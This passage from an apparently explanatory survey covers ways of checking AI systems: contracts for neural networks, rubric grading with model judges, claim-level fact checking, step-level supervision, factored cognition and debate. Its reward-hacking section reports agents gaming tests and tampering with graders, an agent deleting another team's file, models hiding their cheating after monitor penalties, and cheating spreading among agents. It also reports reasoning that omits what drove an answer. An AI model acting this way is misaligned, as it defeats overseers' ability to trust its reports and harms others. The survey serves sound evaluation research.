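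This means that the output must be within 1.25 of −2*x*₀ + *x*₁, which would cancel the car's drift since the previous reading and bring it back to the middle. Substituting this into the model of the car gives

next position = change in wind − 2 × current reading's error + previous reading's error + network's deviation from −2*x*₀ + *x*₁

The car is therefore less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 units from the middle at the next step. The reading there is less than 3.25, so the network's assumption holds again, and the same argument applies at every later step. Tools that analyse the network and the physics together can rarely guarantee safety for more than a few hundred steps.

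Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in four proof assistants, then used one of them to verify a simulated device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network's contract requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to stay within a safe limit. The proof shows that if the network meets this contract and doses are far enough apart, the concentration never exceeds the limit. The contract covers overdoses but not whether the patient recovers, so a network that never gave the drug would also satisfy it.

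The proof assistant accepts the solver's result without checking it, so a fault in the solver or in Vehicle could invalidate the conclusion. Daggitt and colleagues expect that solvers which output checkable proofs could remove much of this risk.

### Assumptions that depend on each other

In the crosswind example, the network's contract depends on the car's position, which depends on the network. Circular dependencies like this can invalidate a proof. Backes and colleagues describe two components, each of which feeds its output to the other. Each assumes that its input is positive and guarantees that its output is positive. If both output −1, both assumptions are false, so both components satisfy their contracts even though neither output is positive.

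The crosswind proof avoids this problem because each step relies only on earlier ones, and the car starts in a safe position. Backes and colleagues' tool enforces a similar rule. To prove a component's assumption, engineers may use any guarantee about earlier moments, but for the present moment they may use only the guarantees of components that come earlier in a fixed order.

*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) reaches a related result for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. Components connected in a chain only need to satisfy their contracts in the ordinary sense, but components in a feedback loop generally need to meet a stricter definition of satisfaction. Cars and drones contain feedback loops because their movements change what their sensors measure next.

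### Behaviour that nobody can specify

All these contracts concern quantities that engineers can define, such as distance or concentration. Distance error, for example, is the difference between the reported distance and the true one. Nobody has a comparable definition of "recognises a pedestrian" in terms of a camera's pixels. According to *Generate and Verify* (2020), it is impossible to specify this formally in a way that network verification tools could analyse.

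Defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head doesn't help, because those parts are just as hard to specify, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out. A procedure that could find every pedestrian in an image without mistakes would already do the network's job.

Researchers have proposed ways around this, but each relies on another imperfect definition. In *CAMUS* (2019), a pedestrian is whatever a simulator draws as one, so a proof would cover only simulated pedestrians. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network, trained to recognise stop signs, as part of the specification for the network that drives. The two networks should be trained on different data to avoid systematic errors. Even so, if both miss a sign half covered in snow, the car can drive past it without violating its specification.

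A contract that engineers can write down may still be impossible to prove. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use perception contracts, which list the estimates that are acceptable for each true state of the car. Such a contract has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: the car stays safe whenever its controller acts on an acceptable estimate. Researchers can prove this, because it concerns only ordinary software and physics.
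- Conformance: the perception system gives only acceptable estimates in all the conditions considered. Researchers check this on data, because the effects of light and weather on a camera image are too complex to model exactly.

Miao and colleagues also used such contracts in reverse while a simulated car was driving. For each estimate, they worked out which true states could have produced it and made the controller respond to the most dangerous one. This prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. They think the other 12 may have occurred because the contract they learned from data didn't fully describe the perception system's errors.

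"Gives honest advice" is harder still, because there is no measurable quantity to compare with the truth. Backes and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a requirement that an aircraft remain easy to handle after failures, because ease of handling depends on pilots' subjective ratings. They replaced the requirement with precise conditions, such as keeping the average signal to each actuator within fixed limits. They describe these conditions as necessary for good handling, not as sufficient. An evaluator could likewise require an AI adviser to cite only real documents, but the adviser could still mislead people.

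In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that many open-ended tasks are difficult even to specify. They would use general-purpose AI models only within explicit limits that other components enforce. For example, an engineer can specify that a filter must block every payment above €100, and prove that it does so whatever the language model outputs. But such limits can fail if they rely on a learned component's description of the world. If a perception network leaves out a pedestrian, the planner can work correctly from that description and the vehicle can still hit the person.

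### New environments and retrained networks

The bounds from Vin and colleagues' tool apply only to the simulated system, and the researchers leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment. The method first uses data from one environment to estimate a range for each of the perception system's error rates, and calculates the highest chance of failure, *β*, for any rates within those ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability, 1 − *γ*, that the error rates there also fall within the ranges.

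The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − *γ*, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − *β*. If fog makes errors more common, the confidence falls, so engineers know that the old safety figure may no longer apply. The method needs data from the new environment, and Peper and colleagues have demonstrated it only on two simulated tasks.

Retraining a network can also invalidate earlier evidence. Engineers who test only the whole system have to test everything again after any change, but with contracts they can often check only the component that changed. If they retrain the crosswind car's network, they have to run the solver again, but the proof about the car still holds if the new network satisfies the same contract. If they retrain the emergency brake's camera, the proofs and the radar and laser guarantees still apply, but they have to repeat the perception tests for the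 other 65% of situations.

A new controller could also make those tests out of date, even with the same sensors. The car would brake at different moments and so meet different situations from those in which the old tests measured how often perception succeeded. Testing components inside the running system makes their results valid to combine, but a change to one component can then require new tests of another. A contract proved for every allowed input doesn't have this problem.

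## Grading outputs and reasoning piece by piece

Engineers can write a contract for a distance sensor because they can measure distance, but nobody can write one for a good research report. People can often agree on smaller things that a good report must contain, so evaluators divide up the system's output by splitting a task into requirements, a text into claims, or an argument into steps.

### Marking against a tree of requirements

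A rubric is a list of requirements, each weighted by how much it counts. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to measure how well AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a 2024 conference and has to write code from scratch that reproduces the paper's results. Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours.

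For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors spent several weeks dividing the task into a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the agent reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level has one requirement per contribution, and lower levels have narrower ones, such as having trained a certain model with the paper's settings. They kept dividing until an expert could check each of the lowest requirements in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these lowest requirements in total.

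A language model gives each of these a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail. Every requirement further up gets the weighted average of those directly below it:

score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Suppose a paper has a main contribution with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. For the main contribution, the agent wrote the right code (weight 2) and ran it (weight 2), but the results don't match the paper's (weight 1). That gives 4/5 = 0.8. For the minor one, it met one of two equally weighted requirements, which gives 0.5. The total is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5)/4 = 72.5%, even though the agent failed to reproduce the main result.

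Starace and colleagues chose this rule to give credit for partial progress, and it suits that purpose because the score estimates how much of the work an agent did. Judging whether the agent replicated the paper requires a stricter rule, under which every essential requirement must pass. The trees are meant to support that rule too, since meeting all the requirements below another one should be enough to meet it. This coverage condition depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the tree.

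Scores also depend on the kind of requirement being graded. A cheaper version of the test grades only whether the code appears correct, without running it. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one. Its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would mean one score predicts the other exactly, so code that looks right to a judge is weak evidence that the results will match.

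To test the judge, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The model they chose, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83 against these grades, where F1 penalises both wrong passes and wrong fails. Random verdicts scored 0.49. Grading one attempt with o3-mini cost about $66. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830.

A judge's mistakes usually don't cancel out, even over hundreds of requirements. If an agent really meets 20% of the requirements, and the judge is right 83% of the time on met and unmet ones alike, the judge will pass 0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 80% = 30.2% of them. Because there are four times as many unmet requirements as met ones, the judge wrongly passes four times as many as it wrongly fails, and the measured score is about 50% higher than the true one. Adding more requirements would make the measured score more stable but no more accurate.

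### Itemised scores and overall scores

Newer models often apply a requirement much as a person would. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a language model scored 100 agent runs on 1,080 rubric items, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points. The model's score matched the psychologists' on 91.8% of items. Where they differed, the model most often gave 2 points for an item that the psychologists considered only partly met. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested replacing one of several human graders with a language model on students' answers in economics and medical education. For 91 of 103 criteria, agreement within the group didn't fall. The best model and settings varied between criteria, so the study recommends comparing a model with human graders on each criterion before using it.

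Judges agree less about the best work. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two language models' verdicts on 931 criteria for reports by three AI research tools. The models agreed 78.5% of the time, but they would have agreed about 54% of the time if they had passed items at random at the same rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest tool, 0.40 for the strongest, and only 0.31 for the strongest tool's most important criteria. Agreement is lower for strong reports because they leave mostly borderline cases, while weak reports obviously fail many requirements. The verdicts are therefore least dependable when someone is choosing between two leading systems.

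Models can also agree and still be wrong. In *Rubricon* (2026), which generates rubrics automatically, GPT-5 mini gave consistent verdicts on 97.2% of criteria over eight repeated runs, but a judge that always made the same mistake would also be consistent. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics to make them clearer increased agreement among language models but not between models and people. Perhaps the rewriting resolved ambiguities in a way the human graders would not have chosen.

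It is less certain that itemised scores match experts better than overall scores do. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* cites research finding that language models agree with people more on factual criteria than on an overall score, but that people find an overall score easier to give. It also cites a study that found no significant difference between ChatGPT's overall essay scores and human ones. The paper's own data can't settle the question, because its human graders marked only the separate criteria and the researchers added up those marks to get an overall score.

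In training, as in the calibration results for agent runs, separate scoring helped in some respects but not others. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model on medical questions by rewarding it for meeting rubric items. It scored up to about 30% higher than a model rewarded according to an overall rating. But in the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score, instead of separate verdicts that were then added up. The final test also used rubrics, which may have favoured this kind of training. A list of requirements seems to help a model judge, but it is much less clear that judging them one by one and adding up the results is the best way to use the list. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites work in which querying each criterion separately helped but more complex rubrics reduced agreement with people.

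### What the weights reward

Even if every verdict is right, the total depends on which qualities the rubric lists and how heavily it weights them. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked 6 essays by school students and 24 by language models, using a rubric with 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average. They did better on formal features and organisation, but the school students' essays had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing.

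Changing a rubric's weights can reverse the ranking of two essays. If one essay gets 90 for form and 50 for creativity, and another gets 60 and 80, the first wins by 78 to 66 when form counts for 70% of the total and creativity for 30%, but loses by 62 to 74 when those weights are swapped. Both sets of totals are correct, but they reflect different views of what makes an essay good.

The three readers also agreed least on the criteria where the school students did well. Dropping criteria on which judges disagree makes the scores more dependable, and *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a method that improved agreement with human verdicts this way. But if a rubric dropped creativity or gave it no weight, the total would no longer reflect it. Someone who read only the total would not notice, just as someone who read only the summary of the coffee-machine lease would not notice the missing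 charge.

### Checking claims one at a time

Everything in a piece of factual writing usually has to be true. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which uses a language model to split a text into short statements, each containing one piece of information. It then checks each statement against a source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. For biographies written by a model, the automatic version's accuracy estimates were within about 2 percentage points of human checkers' figures, and it cost far less. FActScore also shows which statements are unsupported, which a single score for the whole text does not.

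The score depends on how one splits the text. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" contains one error, since she won two.

| Split | Statements supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won three Nobel Prizes | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Was born; born in Warsaw; born in 1867; won a Nobel Prize; won three | 4 of 5 | 80% |

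All the verdicts in the table are right. Two systems can be compared by such scores only if the same method splits both systems' texts. Even then, padding a text with repetitive or trivial statements can inflate its score, as Zhengping Jiang and colleagues showed in 2024. They proposed counting only statements that are informative and don't repeat one another.

Splitting also discards the relations between statements. To measure the effect of this loss, Zheng and colleagues built MontageLie, a collection of summaries whose events are shuffled to four different degrees. They define the degree of shuffling as the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. The heaviest shuffling reverses 80 to 90% of pairs and the lightest 5 to 15%, which is about three to six of the 45 pairs in a summary with ten events. People who checked a sample of 200 altered summaries found that nearly all contained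 the original events but had a different meaning.

The table shows how well several methods told honest summaries from altered ones. A score of 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Method | What it judges | Heaviest shuffling | Lightest shuffling | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single facts | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
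| DoveScore | Single facts and the order of events | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore gave high scores to both faithful and altered summaries. Zheng and colleagues think sentence-level methods did slightly better because a sentence keeps some of the links between facts that are lost when the facts are separated. This is plausible, but AlignScore, a sentence-level method, also uses a different model from FActScore, so the size of the pieces may not be the only reason.

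DoveScore is the method Zheng and colleagues developed to repair this fault. It separates events, whose order matters, from descriptions, whose order doesn't, and calculates

score = *α* × *S*_E × *S*_O + (1 − *α*) × *S*_D

*S*_E and *S*_D are the shares of events and descriptions that are true, *α* is the share of facts that are events, and *S*_O is the share of pairs of true events that are in the right order. A text with eight events and two descriptions, all true, but with 40% of the pairs of events reversed, scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, whereas FActScore would give it 1.

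DoveScore does much better than FActScore with the same model. But it barely improves on asking that model to judge the whole text, and it does slightly worse when the shuffling is light. It also checks only the relation its designers thought of. A text can also mislead by implying a false cause or quoting someone out of context, and each would need its own check.

### Checking reasoning step by step

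Language models usually write out their reasoning before answering a difficult question. A trainer can reward the model for a correct final answer (**outcome supervision**) or for each correct step (**process supervision**).

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Both produced about as many right answers, but the models reached them differently. With feedback on steps, or feedback from a model that had learned to imitate it, 3.4% of right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

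A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that judging steps could also improve the answers. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition problems for high-school students, and the researchers trained a model to predict whether each step was correct. Another model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the step-checking model's estimated probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% when a model trained only on final answers scored the solutions and 69.6% when the researchers took the most common answer.

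Current models solve such problems easily, so the more lasting question is how well a judge can find a mistake. In *ProcessBench*, published in December 2024, Chujie Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba had experts mark the earliest wrong step in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. A judge has to name that step, or report that there isn't one. If *a* is its accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

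2*ab*/(*a* + *b*)

A judge that approves everything scores 0, because *a* is 0. GPT-4o scored 61.9%, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9%. Models available in late 2026 are far better at mathematics, so these scores are best treated as a minimum for current judges on problems of this kind. For proofs written in Lean, a person only has to judge whether the theorem is stated correctly.

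Steps are harder to define outside mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers reported in January 2025 that they had tried step-checking models while developing R1 and abandoned them. They had difficulty defining a single step in general reasoning and determining whether an intermediate step was correct. They also found that the model being trained learned to exploit the step-checking model. They rewarded final answers and correct formatting instead.

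The written steps also may not be the ones that produced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note giving the supposed answer. They looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, which shows that the hint influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a judge would have read an argument for the answer that left out the reason the model chose it.

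Grading each reasoning step is enough to check some properties of the whole system but not others. If every step of a proof is valid, the theorem is true however the model came up with the proof. But an employer can't tell whether a model screens job applicants fairly by grading the reasons it gives. The model might write equally good reasons for rejecting one applicant and accepting another, even if it decided based on their names. To check for this, the employer has to change the name on an application and compare the decisions, much as an interchange intervention does inside a network.

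### When one error makes the next more likely

An evaluator who knows how often single steps succeed may want to predict how often a long task will. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the product rule. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is about

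*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For an even chance of success, *H* is about 69 steps when *p* is 99% and about 693 when *p* is 99.9%. Raising single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes *H* ten times as long. The illusion in the title is that progress looks slow on short tests when it can be fast on long tasks.

One experiment tested whether accuracy per step stays constant by giving models a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would get all 15 turns right in 86% of trials. Yet the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

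The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had before, so a wrong total carried over from earlier did not count as a new error. Accuracy on single turns still fell. They considered two explanations. The growing length of the conversation might make the task harder, or the model's earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length affected larger models less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history,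 but they too did worse with more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors **self-conditioning**. They suggest that a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

The product rule, applied to first-turn accuracy, therefore gave a forecast that was far too optimistic. The failures were not independent. Testing the parts of a single turn separately would have made the forecast worse, because the models were much more accurate at only looking up numbers, or only adding them, than at doing both.

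Newer models seem to have largely overcome this weakness. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, as today's leading models do, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. Their earlier reasoning was also absent from the record, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. A separate test measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while the best models that answered without reasoning first managed no more than six.

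The evidence doesn't yet show that current agents' errors are independent. The test of stability covered one family of models on one simple task, where looking back was never useful. In real work an agent has to build on what it did before, so it can't ignore its own record. Sinha and colleagues also roughly classified failed runs of older agents on three more realistic tests, and estimated that 20 to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating the same unsuccessful search. Agents can also fail less often than the product rule predicts, because they may notice a mistake and undo it. An evaluator who wants to know how often 500-step tasks succeed has to measure some long tasks, because the success rate can't be calculated from single-step figures alone.

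### When systems learn to satisfy the check

A check that works well on a system trained for other purposes may stop working once developers train the system to pass it. Developers now train agents by reinforcement learning on large numbers of automatically graded tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that such training can lead models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward. This is called **reward hacking**. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

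Training can spread such behaviour, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attempts at a hard task cheat and all pass, while the other 980 are honest and a fifth of them pass. The check then passes 216 attempts, 9% of which are cheats. If training makes each approach as common in the next round as it was among the passes, 9% of the next round's attempts will cheat, then 34%, then 72%. Real training changes a model more gradually, and honest attempts improve as well. But the cheats' advantage is larger when honest attempts succeed less often. An evaluator who had estimated before training that 91% of passes were honest could not use that figure afterwards.

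A model trained on a rubric that rewards citations but not their relevance can raise its score by adding irrelevant citations. Starace and colleagues therefore don't show agents the rubric. This protects a one-off test, but during training a model gradually learns from its scores what the judge rewards.

Several organisations now measure how often agents cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, covers 20 models on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, two models at the bottom of the list. The estimates have considerable uncertainty, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8% for Claude Opus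 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs.

Gray Swan also counts behaviour that no check would reward in itself. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A check that measured only free space would have passed the run.

| Source | Setting | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 20 models, ordinary tasks | 0.8% to 62.8% |
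| Thaman | 13 models, tasks with natural shortcuts | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI | 5 models, computer-security exercises | 7.8% to 14.1% |

The second row comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), where agents could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby files or tamper with the code that graded them. The third comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which counted attempts to go outside a task's permitted scope or break its rules. A Chinese news article, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), lists the figures for each model. The rates in the table aren't comparable, because each organisation chose its own tasks and definition, but they show that current agents differ greatly and that the best ones rarely cheat on the tasks tested. Training on automatic checks therefore doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, but a pass from one agent can be much weaker evidence than the same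 pass from another.

Measuring cheating requires another check, which can also miss cases. AISI used a language model to read the record of each run, and describes its figures as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little. Efroni avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks and automatically detecting when an agent takes one. This makes the verdicts dependable, but only for those shortcuts.

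Models often reveal in their written reasoning that they are cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that agents stated a rationale for the exploit in 72% of cases. A monitor that looked only for such statements would miss the other 28%. Using the monitor in training can make cheating harder to detect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

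Cheating can also spread between agents that work on parts of the same task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted and 34% if an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A reviewer that catches bad work therefore has to keep other agents from seeing it, and a cheating rate measured on agents working alone may be far too low for a team.

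## Giving hard questions to weaker evaluators

Grading an output piece by piece works only if somebody can judge each piece. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses the difficulty of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. A judge can't tell from reading the designs, and waiting for evidence of how well they work would take about ten years. But she can ask which one costs less, which one serves passengers better, and what could go wrong with either. If those questions are also too hard, she can divide them again. For example, she can compare construction and maintenance costs separately, and estimate construction costs from similar projects elsewhere. Once every remaining question is easy, she answers those and combines the answers step by step until she can answer the original question.

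Researchers call this approach **factored cognition**. The questions form a tree, with the hard question at the top and the easy ones, the leaves, at the bottom. A different person or model can answer each question, seeing only that question and the answers to those directly below it. The composition rule is the evaluator's judgement of how those answers fit together, which can involve values as well as facts. In the transport example, someone has to decide how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones.

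### Training a model with its own help

Christiano had earlier described an ideal version of such a tree, called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if the person had the same machine. Each copy of the person can therefore consult more copies, without end. No copy has to do much work, but the whole tree might answer questions that no single person could, if the copies think of useful subquestions.

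**Amplification** approximates this tree with a language model or other learned system. A person divides a question into subquestions, several copies of the model answer them, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions they could answer alone. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next.

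Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial tasks. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its position after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers, although nobody gave it the answers to the hard questions. Training used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of right answers.

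However, a hand-written program divided the questions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from divided questions, but not that people can divide the questions they care about.

### Summarising books that the judges haven't read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a similar method with human judges in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a program cut each book into short sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained.

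People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two. They compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Training on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also got lower ratings than the model's work on any of the separate steps. Mistakes from lower levels had accumulated, and someone judging a higher level saw only the summaries from the level below, not the original passages.

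Some mistakes came from the division itself. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues also describe how the summary of a book could miss its main theme even if every chapter summary were good. The book might show love or resentment building up through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

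Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it into parts to summarise it. But people still have the same problem when they supervise work that is too long for them to read.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. People who had not read the review then judged single steps, such as whether a subclaim followed from its quotations. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

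The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 such arguments, 24 of them for true claims. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With subclaims, the best method of combining the judgements passed 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 true ones. The researchers chose this method after seeing the results. Under two other methods that they report, only 60% of the claims that passed were true.

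One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. The evidence of their age was scattered across the review, so the second expert couldn't refute the claim with a short quotation. Judges also tended to overlook missing evidence. Under one way of combining judgements, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases people hadn't noticed that part of the claim had no evidence.

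### Whether hard questions divide into easy ones

Factored cognition assumes that people can divide hard questions into easy ones that need little context. Christiano and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to organisations, which often achieve things that no individual could. They expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no conflicting interests and can work one after another. The division also doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only slightly better than one, training can produce a slightly better model, and the process can repeat with that model.

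Critics reply that organisations and assembly lines show only that people can divide some problems. Amplification has to handle every subquestion that comes up, and even one that nobody can divide may make the answer that depends on it wrong. Wentworth's objection to giving weak overseers small pieces also applies, since more pieces take more work to combine.

Passing on context takes time too. In an informal experiment called the Relay Game, people took ten-minute turns at a problem and left notes for whoever came next. One participant recalled that reading the notes sometimes took the whole turn, and that the most productive turns began with a clear next step. The groups found the mathematical problems hard, but the choice of problems, the teams or the software may have been the reason.

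Barnes and Christiano raised a different difficulty in *Debate update* (2020). Experts can be justifiably confident of many more things than they can prove to a layperson in small steps, because they rely on concepts and intuitions built from experience. A model trained on huge amounts of data may likewise reach a correct answer even if the only argument for it that a person can follow is extremely long, or if no such argument exists.

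The experiments support a modest version of the premise, that some tasks can be usefully divided. They don't justify assuming this of any given question, and Wu and colleagues regard it as an open problem which kinds of task are suitable.

### Checking one path through the tree

Even a good division can produce more questions than anyone could answer. If every question splits in two and it takes 20 levels to reach easy ones, the tree of questions ends in about a million of them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed **debate**, in which the judge needs to check only one path through the tree. One model defends a claim by dividing it into subclaims. An opposing model picks the subclaim it considers false, the first model divides that one, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge rules on a single easy subclaim.

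If the original claim is false and every division is valid, at least one subclaim is false at each level. An opponent who can always find a false subclaim will reach a false leaf and win. If the claim is true and the first model divides it into true subclaims, the opponent loses whichever path it takes. The judge can learn something about leaves nobody examined, because the opponent could have chosen any of them.

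Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a code review. One model writes a large change to a program, and another looks for faults:

1. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, in which the function calls a software library.
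4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

A human judge can now settle the dispute by looking up which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

### Experiments with debate

Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which a single model argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. But the consultant in these experiments had to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that this can make consultancy look worse than it is. In some earlier experiments, the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge couldn't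 see, so debate may have helped partly by giving the judge evidence rather than by improving the checking.

Elasky and colleagues removed both advantages by letting the judge see the whole problem and without requiring any model to defend an answer it disagreed with. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, it made no measurable difference.

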